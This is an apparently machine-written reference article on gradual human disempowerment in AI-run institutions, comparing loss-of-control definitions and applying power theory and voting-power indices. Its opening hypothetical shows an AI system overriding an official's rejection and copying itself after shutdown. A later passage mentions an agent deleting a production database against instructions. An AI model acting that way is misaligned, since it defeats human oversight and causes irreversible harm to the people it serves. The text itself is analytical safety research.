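# Human disempowerment through loss of relevance in AI-run systems

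## Losing influence without being opposed

Some researchers worry that governments, firms and public services may come to run largely on artificial intelligence (AI), and that people may lose their influence over what those institutions do even if no AI system ever disobeys. Elections, signatures, strikes and complaints would continue but would no longer change anything. Since 2019 this idea has gone by several names, including passive loss of control, accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment. It is less dramatic than the usual meaning of "loss of control" in writing on AI risk, which is that AI systems act against the people who are supposed to direct them.

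For example, a welfare office might use an AI system to read each application for housing support and recommend a decision. An official then signs the decision, which has no legal force without her signature.

One morning the system recommends refusing support to a family, and the official rejects the recommendation. The system logs her rejection as a data-entry error and sends the refusal letter anyway. The office's technicians switch off the routine that did this, and the next day they find a copy of it running on another server. In both cases the system has evaded a clear human order.

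The official in the same office could lose influence even if the system obeyed her perfectly and nobody opposed her. Her rejections may take effect at once, but she has three hundred files to sign each day and has not rejected one since the spring. Or she may reject a handful each week, and the system changes each decision as she asks, but the corrected payment arrives after the landlord has evicted the family.

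*Influence* here means the degree to which an outcome would have been different if a person's or group's input had been different. In a *direct loss of control*, AI systems act against human commands or defeat attempts to correct or stop them, as when the office rejects a letter and the system sends it anyway. In a *loss of relevance*, human influence declines because outcomes stop depending on human input, without anyone or anything opposing that input. This happens to the office when it never rejects a letter, or when its rejections change nothing.

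Rejections that never come and rejections that come too late are slightly different failures. If the payment always arrives after the eviction, the official has lost her influence outright, since the family loses its home whatever she does. Her signature has become a *symbolic input*, which the rules still require but which makes no difference to the outcome. An official who signs three hundred files unread could still change the outcome of any one of them by withholding her signature. But her judgement no longer affects the result, because she would sign each file whether or not the applicant deserved support. She has stopped using her influence but has not yet lost it. How serious the loss is depends a good deal on how long she can go without using that influence, while she forgets the rules and the office sheds the colleagues who knew how to assess a claim by hand.

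The distinction also matters for remedies. Engineers can try to make a disobedient system obey, but even a perfectly obedient system doesn't help an official whose corrections arrive after the eviction. She needs the payments department to work faster, or fewer files to review. The evidence differs too. If a system evades an official's rejections, anyone who checks can find an order in the log and a letter that contradicts it. But when an official never rejects anything, the log shows only agreement, and it would look the same if a careful official were working with an excellent system.

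### How the idea developed

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early version of this worry, and later writers on AI risk have often taken it up. Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, thought the usual picture of a powerful, malicious system taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether he should. In Christiano's alternative, machine learning widens that gap because it lets organisations search a huge number of strategies for whatever improves the measured number. Police forces then reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits, eventually in part by manipulating their customers. In the welfare office, the number might be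 appeals per thousand decisions, which a system can lower by deciding better or by writing letters that discourage people from appealing.

For a while, people notice problems with the measures and fix them. Eventually this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning and is also done by trial and error, with some measurable target. Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper". What people think and say about the future they want has less and less influence on society's course, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

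His remark that leaders may keep their "nominal authority" without real control comes from the other half of the essay, which is about systems that seek influence for themselves. His example is military leaders who issue an order and find it ignored. The phrase would fit the welfare official well, but the military example involves disobedience, so it belongs with direct loss of control.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI (2023) emphasises responsibility. One of its categories covers harm for which no single person or firm is accountable. The taxonomy illustrates this with a story about a "production web", in which companies automate their management step by step, trade more and more with other automated companies, and end up as a network that no human runs. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished decisive risks, which arrive in one abrupt catastrophe,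 from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock they would once have absorbed brings them down. Bales (2024), as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), divided the risks by what people lose. AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in settling humanity's future. Disenfranchisement is closest to loss of relevance, though Bales was writing about takeover by AI.

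*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), later a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the fullest statement of this worry. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people. Citizens and customers influence institutions deliberately when they vote and buy. They also do so without trying, because states need their taxes and firms need their work. If AI becomes the more competitive choice in almost every role, institutions will need people less and be under less pressure to look after them. Small improvements in AI would be enough to cause this, even if AI systems made no coordinated bid for power. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps permanently. The argument depends on whether institutions that stop needing people also stop answering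 to them.

Each of these scenarios involves some opposition to human influence as well as a loss of relevance. In Christiano's essay, the combined effect of millions of systems that optimise for simple targets eventually obstructs attempts at large-scale reform. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing workers to spend money on policy and public opinion, and they expect people who resist automation to lose ground to people who don't. Most of this opposition comes from incentives and other humans, and it doesn't require any AI system to disobey an order. Evidence for a scenario that relies on such opposition is not automatically evidence for one in which human input merely drops out of the process, or vice versa.

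### Which definitions count a slow loss

Regulators, developers and researchers have written their own definitions of loss of control, and the definition people use affects what they look for. Few of these definitions would cover the obedient system in the welfare office, though most would cover the disobedient one.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that a large panel of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, calls this *passive* loss of control. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing them. They may stop because the decisions are so opaque, complex or fast that nobody can check them or has a reason to, or because they strongly trust the systems and no rule requires oversight. Competition can push firms and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. In *active*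 scenarios, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

So in 2025 a slow loss counted even if no system resisted, but it got little further attention. After two paragraphs the discussion turns to active loss, because researchers discuss it more, and it acknowledges near the end that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study". The category also leaves out part of the problem. It concerns failures of oversight, so it doesn't cover the official who oversees the system diligently but whose corrections arrive after the eviction.

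The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) made passive loss even less central. Its general definition of loss of control still describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, but it now calls regaining control "extremely costly or impossible" instead of saying there is "no clear path" to it. A footnote then restricts the section to active loss. The footnote ties passive loss to over-reliance on AI in decision-making and other important functions of society, and a separate section on human autonomy covers part of it. That section is mostly about individuals, such as clinicians who lose skills, people who don't correct a machine's errors and users who grow attached to chatbots. It gives a few lines to the idea that such effects could add up across economic, political and social systems, which it describes as still "highly speculative" and lacking methods for detection or measurement.

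Even without the footnote, the 2026 edition's conditions for loss of control would exclude the obedient office. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy those systems where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. An obedient recommendation system has no such propensity, so the office would not meet the conditions no matter how little the official's signature affects decisions.

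The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more practical weight, since it guides developers on their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Its definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording does not require a sudden event or a system that resists.

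The definition does require that people lose an ability over a *model*, so the obedient office falls outside it. The official can direct the model whenever she likes, and her agency can modify it or switch it off, but she cannot affect whether families keep their homes. The definition also lists possible sources of the risk, among them misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Every item describes a model's behaviour or properties, and people's reliance on models is not included. The wording is that the risk "may" emerge from these sources, so the list is probably open. A harder case would be an agency that has dismissed everyone able to assess a claim by hand. It can switch the model off, but then nobody in the city receives housing support, so one could argue that it has lost the ability to shut the model down. A slow loss of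 influence without that kind of dependence does not count under the Code.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these definitions in their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they pull apart. Read literally, the Code covers the case of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* (in its 2025 wording) does not, since the people involved regained control easily. Stix and colleagues proposed to sort events by degree instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. They then placed the 12 on a graph of severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the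 harm), and distinguished three degrees:

- *Deviation*: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The upper limit is economic damage of about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. None of the 12 scenarios falls here.
- *Bounded loss of control*: an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight scenarios fall here.
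- *Strict loss of control*: an event of maximal severity that is permanent, above all human extinction. Four scenarios fall here.

Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the Bounded and Strict degrees. The disobedient welfare system would therefore be a Deviation, provided the technicians could contain its copies cheaply.

The degrees of loss of control do not presuppose a system that resists. Stix and colleagues say that malfunctions can cause a loss of control as well as misalignment can, and warn that it may be a "creeping problem" in which no one can say when control was lost. But they put human disempowerment out of scope in a footnote, citing its uncertain nature. Their method uses economic damage as the proxy for both severity and persistence and, for lack of data, uses the same estimate for both, so each scenario gets equal scores on the two axes. It would have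 had trouble representing a loss of relevance, which may do little harm on any given day and still be very hard to reverse. A measure of economic losses might also miss the damage, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative disempowerment* in which the economy grows and people may keep considerable wealth while their part in economic decisions shrinks.

A definition of loss of control can allow for gradual losses and still miss those in which the AI system never resists. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could help detect loss of control, treats such loss as a matter of degree in both severity and timing. It quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology in which an AI system "diverges from authorised constraints" until its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or restore an earlier safe state. The institute grades its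 warnings from 0 to 5, and the obedient system in the welfare office would stay at 0 for as long as it ran because it never leaves its authorised constraints.

Uuk and colleagues explicitly exclude slow losses. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They then study only systems that seek power, because they consider a system that resists correction much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is a fair reason to study such systems first. They rated the evidence in 19 studies on eight properties of AI systems, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limits. The evidence covers only systems available by mid-2025. This verdict doesn't make loss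 of relevance more or less plausible, because an official can stop reading files whether or not the system that prepares them is capable of deception.

The definition of control that best fits a slow loss comes from Chin and colleagues. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met, and then to achieve them reliably. They complain that most of the literature deals with losing control of AI systems, while people care about control over things like a dependable supply of food. People might keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling AI. They might also lose it without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough. The obedient welfare office counts as a loss of control under this definition, because the official wants to keep eligible families housed and cannot reliably do so.

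A drawback of Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control is its breadth. They accept that such losses were possible long ago and need nothing like superintelligence. A week-long power cut at the welfare office would qualify. Loss of relevance is narrower because it concerns whether outcomes depend on people's input, and people can fail to reach their goals while having plenty of influence. They can also have their goals met without influencing the outcome. If the system decides every case as the official would have wished, her goals are met on each file she signs, even though she may have had no part in the decision.

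The definitions with the most official standing therefore focus on models that deceive, copy themselves or resist shutdown, and they give nobody a clear reason to check whether an official's signature still changes anything. How much that omission matters depends on three questions. The first is whether people can lose relevance at all when somebody nearly always seems able to turn the system off. The second is how to measure the influence of an official, a voter or a workforce, since it depends on what would have happened if they had acted differently. The third is what evidence would show that people in a particular institution have become irrelevant, rather than that a system is working against them or that they and the system simply agree.

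## What it means to influence an outcome

The definition of influence above compares what happened with what would have happened if someone's input had been different. Political scientists have used such comparisons since the 1950s, and their disputes show where the definition needs more care.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something they would not otherwise do. He imagined a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman who diverts traffic at a junction where most cars normally go straight does have some power over the drivers.

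Dahl measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ the probability if A doesn't. The amount of power is M = p₁ − p₂. In his example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1%, so the request gives the professor no power over Jones's reading. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as it is for a father whose son goes swimming whenever the father asks him to mow the lawn.

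Suppose a family has a 90% chance of keeping its home if the welfare official overturns a refusal, and a 10% chance if she signs it. Her influence over whether they keep the home is 0.8. If the corrected payment always arrives after the eviction, the chance is 10% either way and her influence over that outcome is zero, but her influence over whether the agency sends a payment is still close to 1. This case shows why Dahl wanted any statement about power to include its scope, meaning the responses it covers.

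Dahl confined power to relations among people, which is awkward when software stands between the official and the family. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes another approach, in which influence is essentially the ability to restrict which outcomes can occur. That approach suits the welfare office better because the official can have influence without anyone yielding to her.

Dahl added that the act has to come before the response. He described a company president whose top officials comply with every new policy he announces, but the head of sales had suggested each policy to him first. The welfare official is in a similar position when she signs whatever the system recommends. Payments match her signatures almost perfectly, but both follow the recommendation. To find out whether her signature matters, somebody has to see what happens when she departs from the recommendation.

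### Power and luck

A person can get everything she wants without having any power. Brian Barry made this point in a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote and criticise the article in *Power and Luck*. Barry defined *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as how much trying increases that probability. The more opposition an actor can overcome, the more power it has. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not necessarily more powerful.

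*Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a study of voting rules, states Barry's idea as an equation: success = decisiveness + luck. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for, and decisive if her vote was also crucial to it. The study suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better name for "luck".

Two hypothetical cities use AI systems to run housing support. For ten years, every decision in both cities matches what the residents want. Then the residents change their minds and want the cities to house people who have just left prison. Only the first city's system changes its policy. The second city's residents had been lucky for ten years, and all their success was irrelevance in the equation's sense. The two cities' records were identical until the residents' wishes changed, so a record of satisfied wishes can't show whether people have influence.

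The first system might have learned of the new wish from ordinary conversation, without anyone asking. By Barry's wording this would be luck, since nobody tried. It seems better to count it as influence, because the policy follows what residents want. But they have no say in which of their wishes the system acts on, or when.

Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to whole groups. As Lukes and Haglund report, he called capitalists "systematically lucky" because elections and short time horizons stop governments from replacing capitalism, whether or not any capitalist acts. He distinguished luck from power by whether a group can respond when someone challenges its interests. Lukes and Haglund reply that a match between outcomes and a group's interests that persists for decades needs a better explanation than luck. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses,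 since a government's electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave. *Capitalists Rule Ok?* (Barry 2002) also rejected Dowding's conclusion, arguing that any account on which voters have power over politicians, and consumers over producers, must also give owners of capital power over government. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding 2003) defended Dowding's definitions as producing fewer anomalies.

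The same question arises about ordinary workers and taxpayers. A government that needs their money may look after them before they ask. They have leverage, which is a kind of power, if they could withhold the money when the government stopped looking after them; otherwise they have been lucky in Dowding's sense. His challenge test seems to me the right way to tell leverage from luck, even if "luck" is a poor explanation of why the arrangement lasts.

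### Power that nobody uses

An official who could refuse but never does has an ability she isn't using. Lukes and Haglund see no reason to deny that such people have power, and they point out that inaction can even display it. Their example is the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by declining to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Someone who goes along with a demand may be showing weakness, in which case refusing would assert power.

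People can be unable to use an ability they formally have because they don't know they have it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that a person who doesn't know she has the means to interfere has only a "material power" of interfering and, strictly speaking, is unable to interfere. He was writing about people who might dominate others, but the point also applies to an official who has never learned that she may overturn a recommendation.

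She may also know that she can overturn a refusal but have no idea when she should. Suppose that one refusal in fifty is a mistake and that she has forgotten how to assess a claim. If she overturned refusals at random, she would reverse forty-nine sound ones, on average, for every mistake she corrected. By Dahl's subtraction she has great power over each family, because her choice settles what happens to it. Barry defines power as the ability to move outcomes in the direction one desires. She wants the right families to be housed, so by his definition her power can fade to very little while she is still able to overturn any refusal.

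### Depending on goodwill

In the account of freedom that Philip Pettit set out in a 1997 book, a person is free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere in her affairs on an arbitrary, or uncontrolled, basis. Pettit and other republicans call this condition *non-domination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains it with the case of a kindly slave-owner who has the legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. Republicans think it is absurd to define freedom as the absence of interference, because these slaves would then be fairly free, and a slave would become freer as he got better at humouring his master.

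Pettit's more recent example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. The worker speaks freely only because the employer is willing to let him. Pettit considers that dependence a loss even if the employer never changes her mind.

The slave who humours his master also shows that a person can have influence while being dominated. He changes how his master treats him, so he has influence by Dahl's measure, but only for as long as his master remains susceptible to charm. A hermit, by contrast, may have no master but also no influence over anyone. Influence that depends on another's indulgence is worth less than influence that institutions protect, and a measure based only on present outcomes will not show the difference.

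Whether an AI system can dominate anyone is less clear. Pettit holds that a dominator must have a will and be aware of its power. An agency that can alter the system as it pleases would meet these conditions more easily than the system itself. Republican theorists also disagree about what makes power uncontrolled. On one view, power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it. A system that applied published housing rules without exception would then dominate nobody, even if residents could never change the rules. On the other view, the people concerned must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If Bob refuses to give her the key tonight, he is following her instructions. The housing system would fail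 this test because nobody subject to its rules could change them.

### Agendas and wants

Steven Lukes (1974) distinguished three dimensions of power, extending the study of influence beyond open disputes. The first is the power to win formal decisions. Dahl took this approach in studying New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s, focusing on the decision eventually reached on each issue, according to an open textbook from SLCC Pressbooks. The second is power over which issues come up at all, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had accused the first approach of neglecting. The third is power over what people want.

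The welfare official might have a lot of influence in the first dimension and little in the other two. Whenever she disputes a recommendation, her decision stands. But the system only lets her refuse support or grant it for three months. It leaves out the emergency payment, which the rules allow and she would often have preferred. Whoever designed the list of options has agenda control over her. Dahl's subtraction can still detect this if someone compares her decisions with those she would make from the full list.

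The third dimension is harder to test. Suppose that after two years of reading the system's well-written reasons, the official comes to believe that families who miss an appointment don't deserve help, though she once thought the opposite. She and the system now agree, and if she changed her mind tomorrow, its decisions would change too. The system would pass the test that the second city failed, yet it has done much to shape what she wants. We can detect this influence only by asking what she would have wanted without the system.

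Lukes and Haglund describe several ways in which power can shape what people want. People may lower their hopes to what seems feasible, or they may base their wants on false information. Lukes and Haglund cite the campaign to repeal the US estate tax, whose supporters often presented it as help for small farmers, although farm property made up a tiny share of the assets taxed. They concede that it is hard to know when a want is genuinely one's own. Training and conversation with colleagues also shape an official's views, and nobody thinks that this makes her powerless. One partial check is whether she would keep a view after learning how she came to hold it.

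A dispute between Dowding and his critics bears on whether people can lose relevance without an opponent. Dowding warned against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that powerful people must be stopping those who are powerless. Groups can fail to get what they want because their members are scattered or can't organise. Lukes and Haglund accept that power has to be shown in each case, but they object that a situation may look like nobody's doing only because the analyst has ignored its history. Workers may fail to organise partly because earlier governments left them with weak legal protection. In the welfare office, a manager set the official's load of three hundred files a day and may have known that she couldn't read them all, even if the number looks like an impersonal fact about her job. People can lose relevance without opposition, as Dowding's argument suggests, but an investigator should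 look at who designed the process before concluding that this happened.

### Outweighed votes and unconnected buttons

Comparing what happened with what would have happened can miss influence when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose the official refuses a family's claim on the same day that the council freezes all new payments. Either decision alone would have stopped the money, so reversing only one would have changed nothing, even though together they determined the outcome.

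Varying the other inputs as well solves this problem. In any month without a freeze, the official's decision determines whether the family receives support, so she has influence even though her decision made no difference that day. Barry's definition already works this way, since it measures power over a range of circumstances. The same reasoning applies when the official and the system independently reach the same decision on a file. Their agreement doesn't make her irrelevant, because her influence depends on what would happen on a file where they disagreed.

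An input is purely symbolic if it would make no difference to the outcome under any combination of the other inputs. For example, if the "reject" button on the official's screen isn't connected to anything, pressing it will never change a decision, whatever anyone else does. Dahl made some connection between the parties a necessary condition of power, partly so that researchers could rule out cases like this early. An input is outweighed if it made no difference but would have under some other combination of the other inputs. Suppose the official sits on a panel of three that decides by majority, and both her colleagues vote to refuse. Her vote to approve doesn't change the result, but it would have if one colleague had also voted to approve.

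An input can be connected to an outcome and still have no practical effect on it. Suppose the official votes alongside eight copies of one AI model, and five votes decide. Her vote matters only if the copies split four against four, and identical copies given the same file may never do so. Formally she is one of nine voters, but in practice she may have no more influence than if she were pressing the unconnected button. A measure of influence therefore has to account for how likely each combination of the other votes is, and formulas for voting power can be used for this.

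Large elections present a different difficulty, because voters can decide a result together even when none of them could have changed it alone. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, explain that votes are pivotal when an option wins by a single vote. The winning votes are then jointly sufficient for the result, and each one is necessary. If an option wins by 60 votes to 40, no single vote was necessary, but the hundred voters still decided the result, because it would have been different if eleven of the majority had switched. Any 51 of the hundred voters form a decisive coalition, which means that if they all vote the same way, they settle the outcome whatever the others do.

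Citizens would have lost relevance if a large majority could change its vote without changing the outcome. This might happen if a city voted out its mayor over housing policy but no successor could rewrite the system that runs that policy. The fact that one citizen's vote almost never matters doesn't show a loss of relevance, because that was true long before automation.

Even where a group could change the outcome, its members may be unable to act together. Three thousand families who object to the same rule might force the agency to drop it, but they may not know about one another. They have collective influence only to the extent that they can find one another and coordinate.

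### What well-served people might lose

If an AI system houses every eligible family on time, it isn't obvious that anyone should care whether the official's signature still matters. On a welfare-based view, nobody should, because influence is valuable only as a means to good outcomes. *Success versus decisiveness* argues similarly that the chance of getting the result they voted for seems more relevant to voters than whether their own vote was crucial. On the welfare-based view, an official who insisted on her importance while families were doing well would be protecting her own status.

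The main difficulty for the welfare-based view is who decides whether people are well served. If people judge by their own satisfaction, a system could satisfy them by shaping what they want. If someone else judges their interests, they need a way to correct that judgement when it is wrong. Defenders of the view can accept this and keep enough human influence to catch mistakes. But they would have to keep that influence even in years when the system made no mistakes, since nobody could know in advance which years those would be.

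A second answer appeals to autonomy. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl (2022) point out that it is easy to imagine an autocracy with better consequences than a democracy, so good results can't be all that makes democracy valuable. They defend the traditional idea that citizens author their political affairs by taking part in self-government. Sceptics reply that each citizen has only a say in a collective choice, and that this is very different from the choice being up to her. Lovett and Zuehl respond that citizens can be *joint* authors. If so, people whose votes had become symbolic would lose that authorship however well the system treated them.

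But many voters may not have much of this autonomy to lose. Lovett (2020) argued that if voters are as ignorant, irrational and malleable as is widely believed, democracy can't give them this part of its value. People who don't know what their choices will lead to, or who take their views from others in the wrong way, aren't governing themselves even when their votes count. The objection applies less to the welfare official, because when she still read her files, she knew what she was deciding and why.

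A third answer concerns democratic legitimacy, or the right to rule. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* examines the widely held belief that democracies have an authority other regimes lack. If people are sometimes obliged to obey a law because it was made democratically, that reason no longer applies to a rule that doesn't depend on their votes, even if it is a good rule. Niko Kolodny bases the case for democracy on a related objection to being placed beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Bistagnino's *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (2025) describes his view, representative government can avoid such inferiority if citizens keep enough control over decisions.

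Estlund asks how much weight the requirement of democracy has if the alternatives would perform "profoundly better". He has in mind giving more votes to people who make better decisions, but the question applies at least as strongly to a much more competent AI system. Kolodny's argument faces a further problem because, as Pettit reports it, only individual, natural persons can stand in relations of inferiority. If an AI system ran everything and no human had more influence over it than any other, nobody would rank beneath another person, so equality among people would give little ground for complaint. To condemn this situation, a theory must require that people have some influence, as well as equal shares of it.

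Finally, people who are well served today by decisions they cannot contest have no assurance of being well served tomorrow. An earlier edition of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry (2003) describes someone whose welfare depends on other people's decisions, against which she has "no come-back". Joseph Priestley made the same complaint in 1769 about Britain's power over its lightly taxed American colonies. He observed that a power that could compel the colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

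Critics of Pettit, including Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, suspect that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. If so, a sufficiently reliable guarantee would do as well as influence, and people could safely give up their say over a system that was certain to keep serving them. Pettit replies that an exceptionally kind master is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power. That won't persuade someone who cares only about security, but such a person would still need the guarantee to hold through changes in the system, the agency that runs it and what the residents want. Until somebody can give such a guarantee, even people who value influence only as a means to welfare have reason to keep the ability to overrule the system, even in years when they don't need it.

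## Measuring influence in collective decisions

People's ability to overrule a system is easiest to measure when a group decides by vote, because the voting rule fixes in advance which combinations of votes win. Lionel Penrose (1946) and John Banzhaf (1965) proposed the standard measure. Take one member of the group and list every way in which the others could vote. Her *Banzhaf power* is the share of these patterns in which she is pivotal, so that changing her own vote would change the result:

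Banzhaf power = (patterns in which she is pivotal) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here n is the number of members. Each votes yes or no, so the other n − 1 can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. The measure is a version of Dahl's subtraction. A member's Banzhaf power is the chance that a proposal passes when she votes for it, minus the chance that it passes when she votes against it, assuming the others all vote by tossing coins.

The number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to how often that member's vote decides the outcome. The handbook chapter *Voting Power* describes a council of three whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal, but none can pass one alone. Each is therefore pivotal in two of the four ways the other two can vote, so the member with 15% has as much power as the member with 48%.

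### A vote that could not matter

Luxembourg's vote could not change the outcome under a voting rule used from 1958 to 1972 by the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. To adopt a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, the Council needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be pivotal, meaning that its vote decided the outcome, only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour. This was impossible because they all held even numbers of votes. For any given country, there were 32 ways the other five could vote for or against a proposal. A large country was pivotal in 10 of these, Belgium and the Netherlands in 6 each, and Luxembourg in none.

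*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that Luxembourg, a textbook example of a powerless voter, had more power than the textbooks suggest. When the treaty didn't require a Commission proposal, a decision needed 12 votes and the approval of four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes together but needed a fourth country, so Luxembourg's vote was decisive if those three voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no. This was 1 of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965, and a compromise in 1966 gave each an informal veto over decisions that affected its vital interests. So Luxembourg could probably have stopped most decisions it cared about enough.

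Luxembourg may also have had influence through its neighbours. In the paper's example, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agree a position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg would be pivotal in half the voting patterns inside this bloc, and the bloc would be pivotal in three of the eight patterns among the large countries. Multiplying these fractions gives Luxembourg a power of 0.1875, the same as Belgium's. A purely symbolic vote therefore doesn't prove the voter is irrelevant. An investigator also has to check the other rules that apply and the alliances the voter can join.

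### Adding AI members to a panel

Suppose the welfare office sends disputed cases to an appeals panel of five people, who decide by majority. Each member is pivotal when the other four split evenly. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote, so each member's Banzhaf power is 0.375.

The office then adds four AI members that always vote together, and a decision now needs five of the nine votes. For any one person, the other four people and the AI bloc can vote in 32 patterns. She is pivotal in only two of them, when the other four people all vote against the bloc. Her power has fallen to 0.0625, a sixth of what it was. The bloc is pivotal unless all five people agree, so it is pivotal in 30 of the 32 ways they can vote. People still hold most of the seats and win whenever they are unanimous.

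The result is slightly milder under Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's rival index, which measures how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time in random order. Each person's power falls from 0.2 to about 0.07, and the bloc has two thirds of the total.

Most of the loss comes from the AI members voting together. If the four voted independently, each person would be pivotal in 70 of 256 voting patterns, a power of about 0.27. The official who votes alongside eight copies of one model also has a power of 0.27 if the copies count as eight separate voters, but zero if they count as one bloc. The right figure depends on how often the copies disagree, which can't be determined from the voting rule.

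The five people on the panel could also act as a bloc. If they took a majority vote among themselves and then all voted the same way, they would win every time. Each person's power would return to 0.375, and the AI members' votes would never affect the outcome. The figure of 0.0625 therefore applies when people don't coordinate.

Banzhaf power also assumes that every pattern of votes is equally likely, which is rarely true of a real panel. Suppose that most appeals are strong, and that each person, and the bloc, independently votes to approve 90% of the time. A person would be pivotal in about 5% of cases on the original panel, but in nearly 7% on the mixed panel, because the bloc sometimes votes no when the other four people all vote yes. Adding the AI members would make her slightly more likely to decide a case. But if the bloc nearly always voted as the other people did, that split would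 almost never occur, and she would hardly ever be pivotal. Banzhaf power is best read as a description of the voting rule that ignores what the members want and how alike they are.

### The RAND model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in government, the economy and society. Both work at RAND, a US policy research organisation. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, which is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether those consist of humans or AI systems.

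The appeals panel shows what these metrics could pick up, counting the AI bloc as a single voter:

| | Five people | Five people and the AI bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | 16 | 32 |
| Share that include a given person | 11 of 16 (69%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Share that include the AI bloc | none | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Minimal decisive coalitions | 10 | 6 |
| Fewest people in a minimal coalition | 3 | 1 |

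A voter who is never pivotal belongs to exactly half of all decisive coalitions, since adding or removing her never changes whether a coalition wins. Each person on the mixed panel belongs to close to half, and is therefore close to the level of someone with no power. The size of minimal coalitions is harder to interpret. They have three seats on the original panel and five on the mixed panel, but this increase doesn't mean that power is more widely shared. The bloc fills four of the five seats in most of the mixed panel's minimal coalitions, so it needs the agreement of only one person.

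Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI could reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. If the office cut its panel from five people to three and then to one, the Banzhaf power of those who remained would rise from 0.375 to 0.5 and then to 1, even though four people had lost all their influence. An average over the remaining members would not reflect this loss, but the size of the minimal coalitions would, falling from three to two to one. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power, as they do on the mixed panel. In *AI agenda control*, people still make the decisions, but AI systems shape which options they see.

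### Controlling the result without a vote

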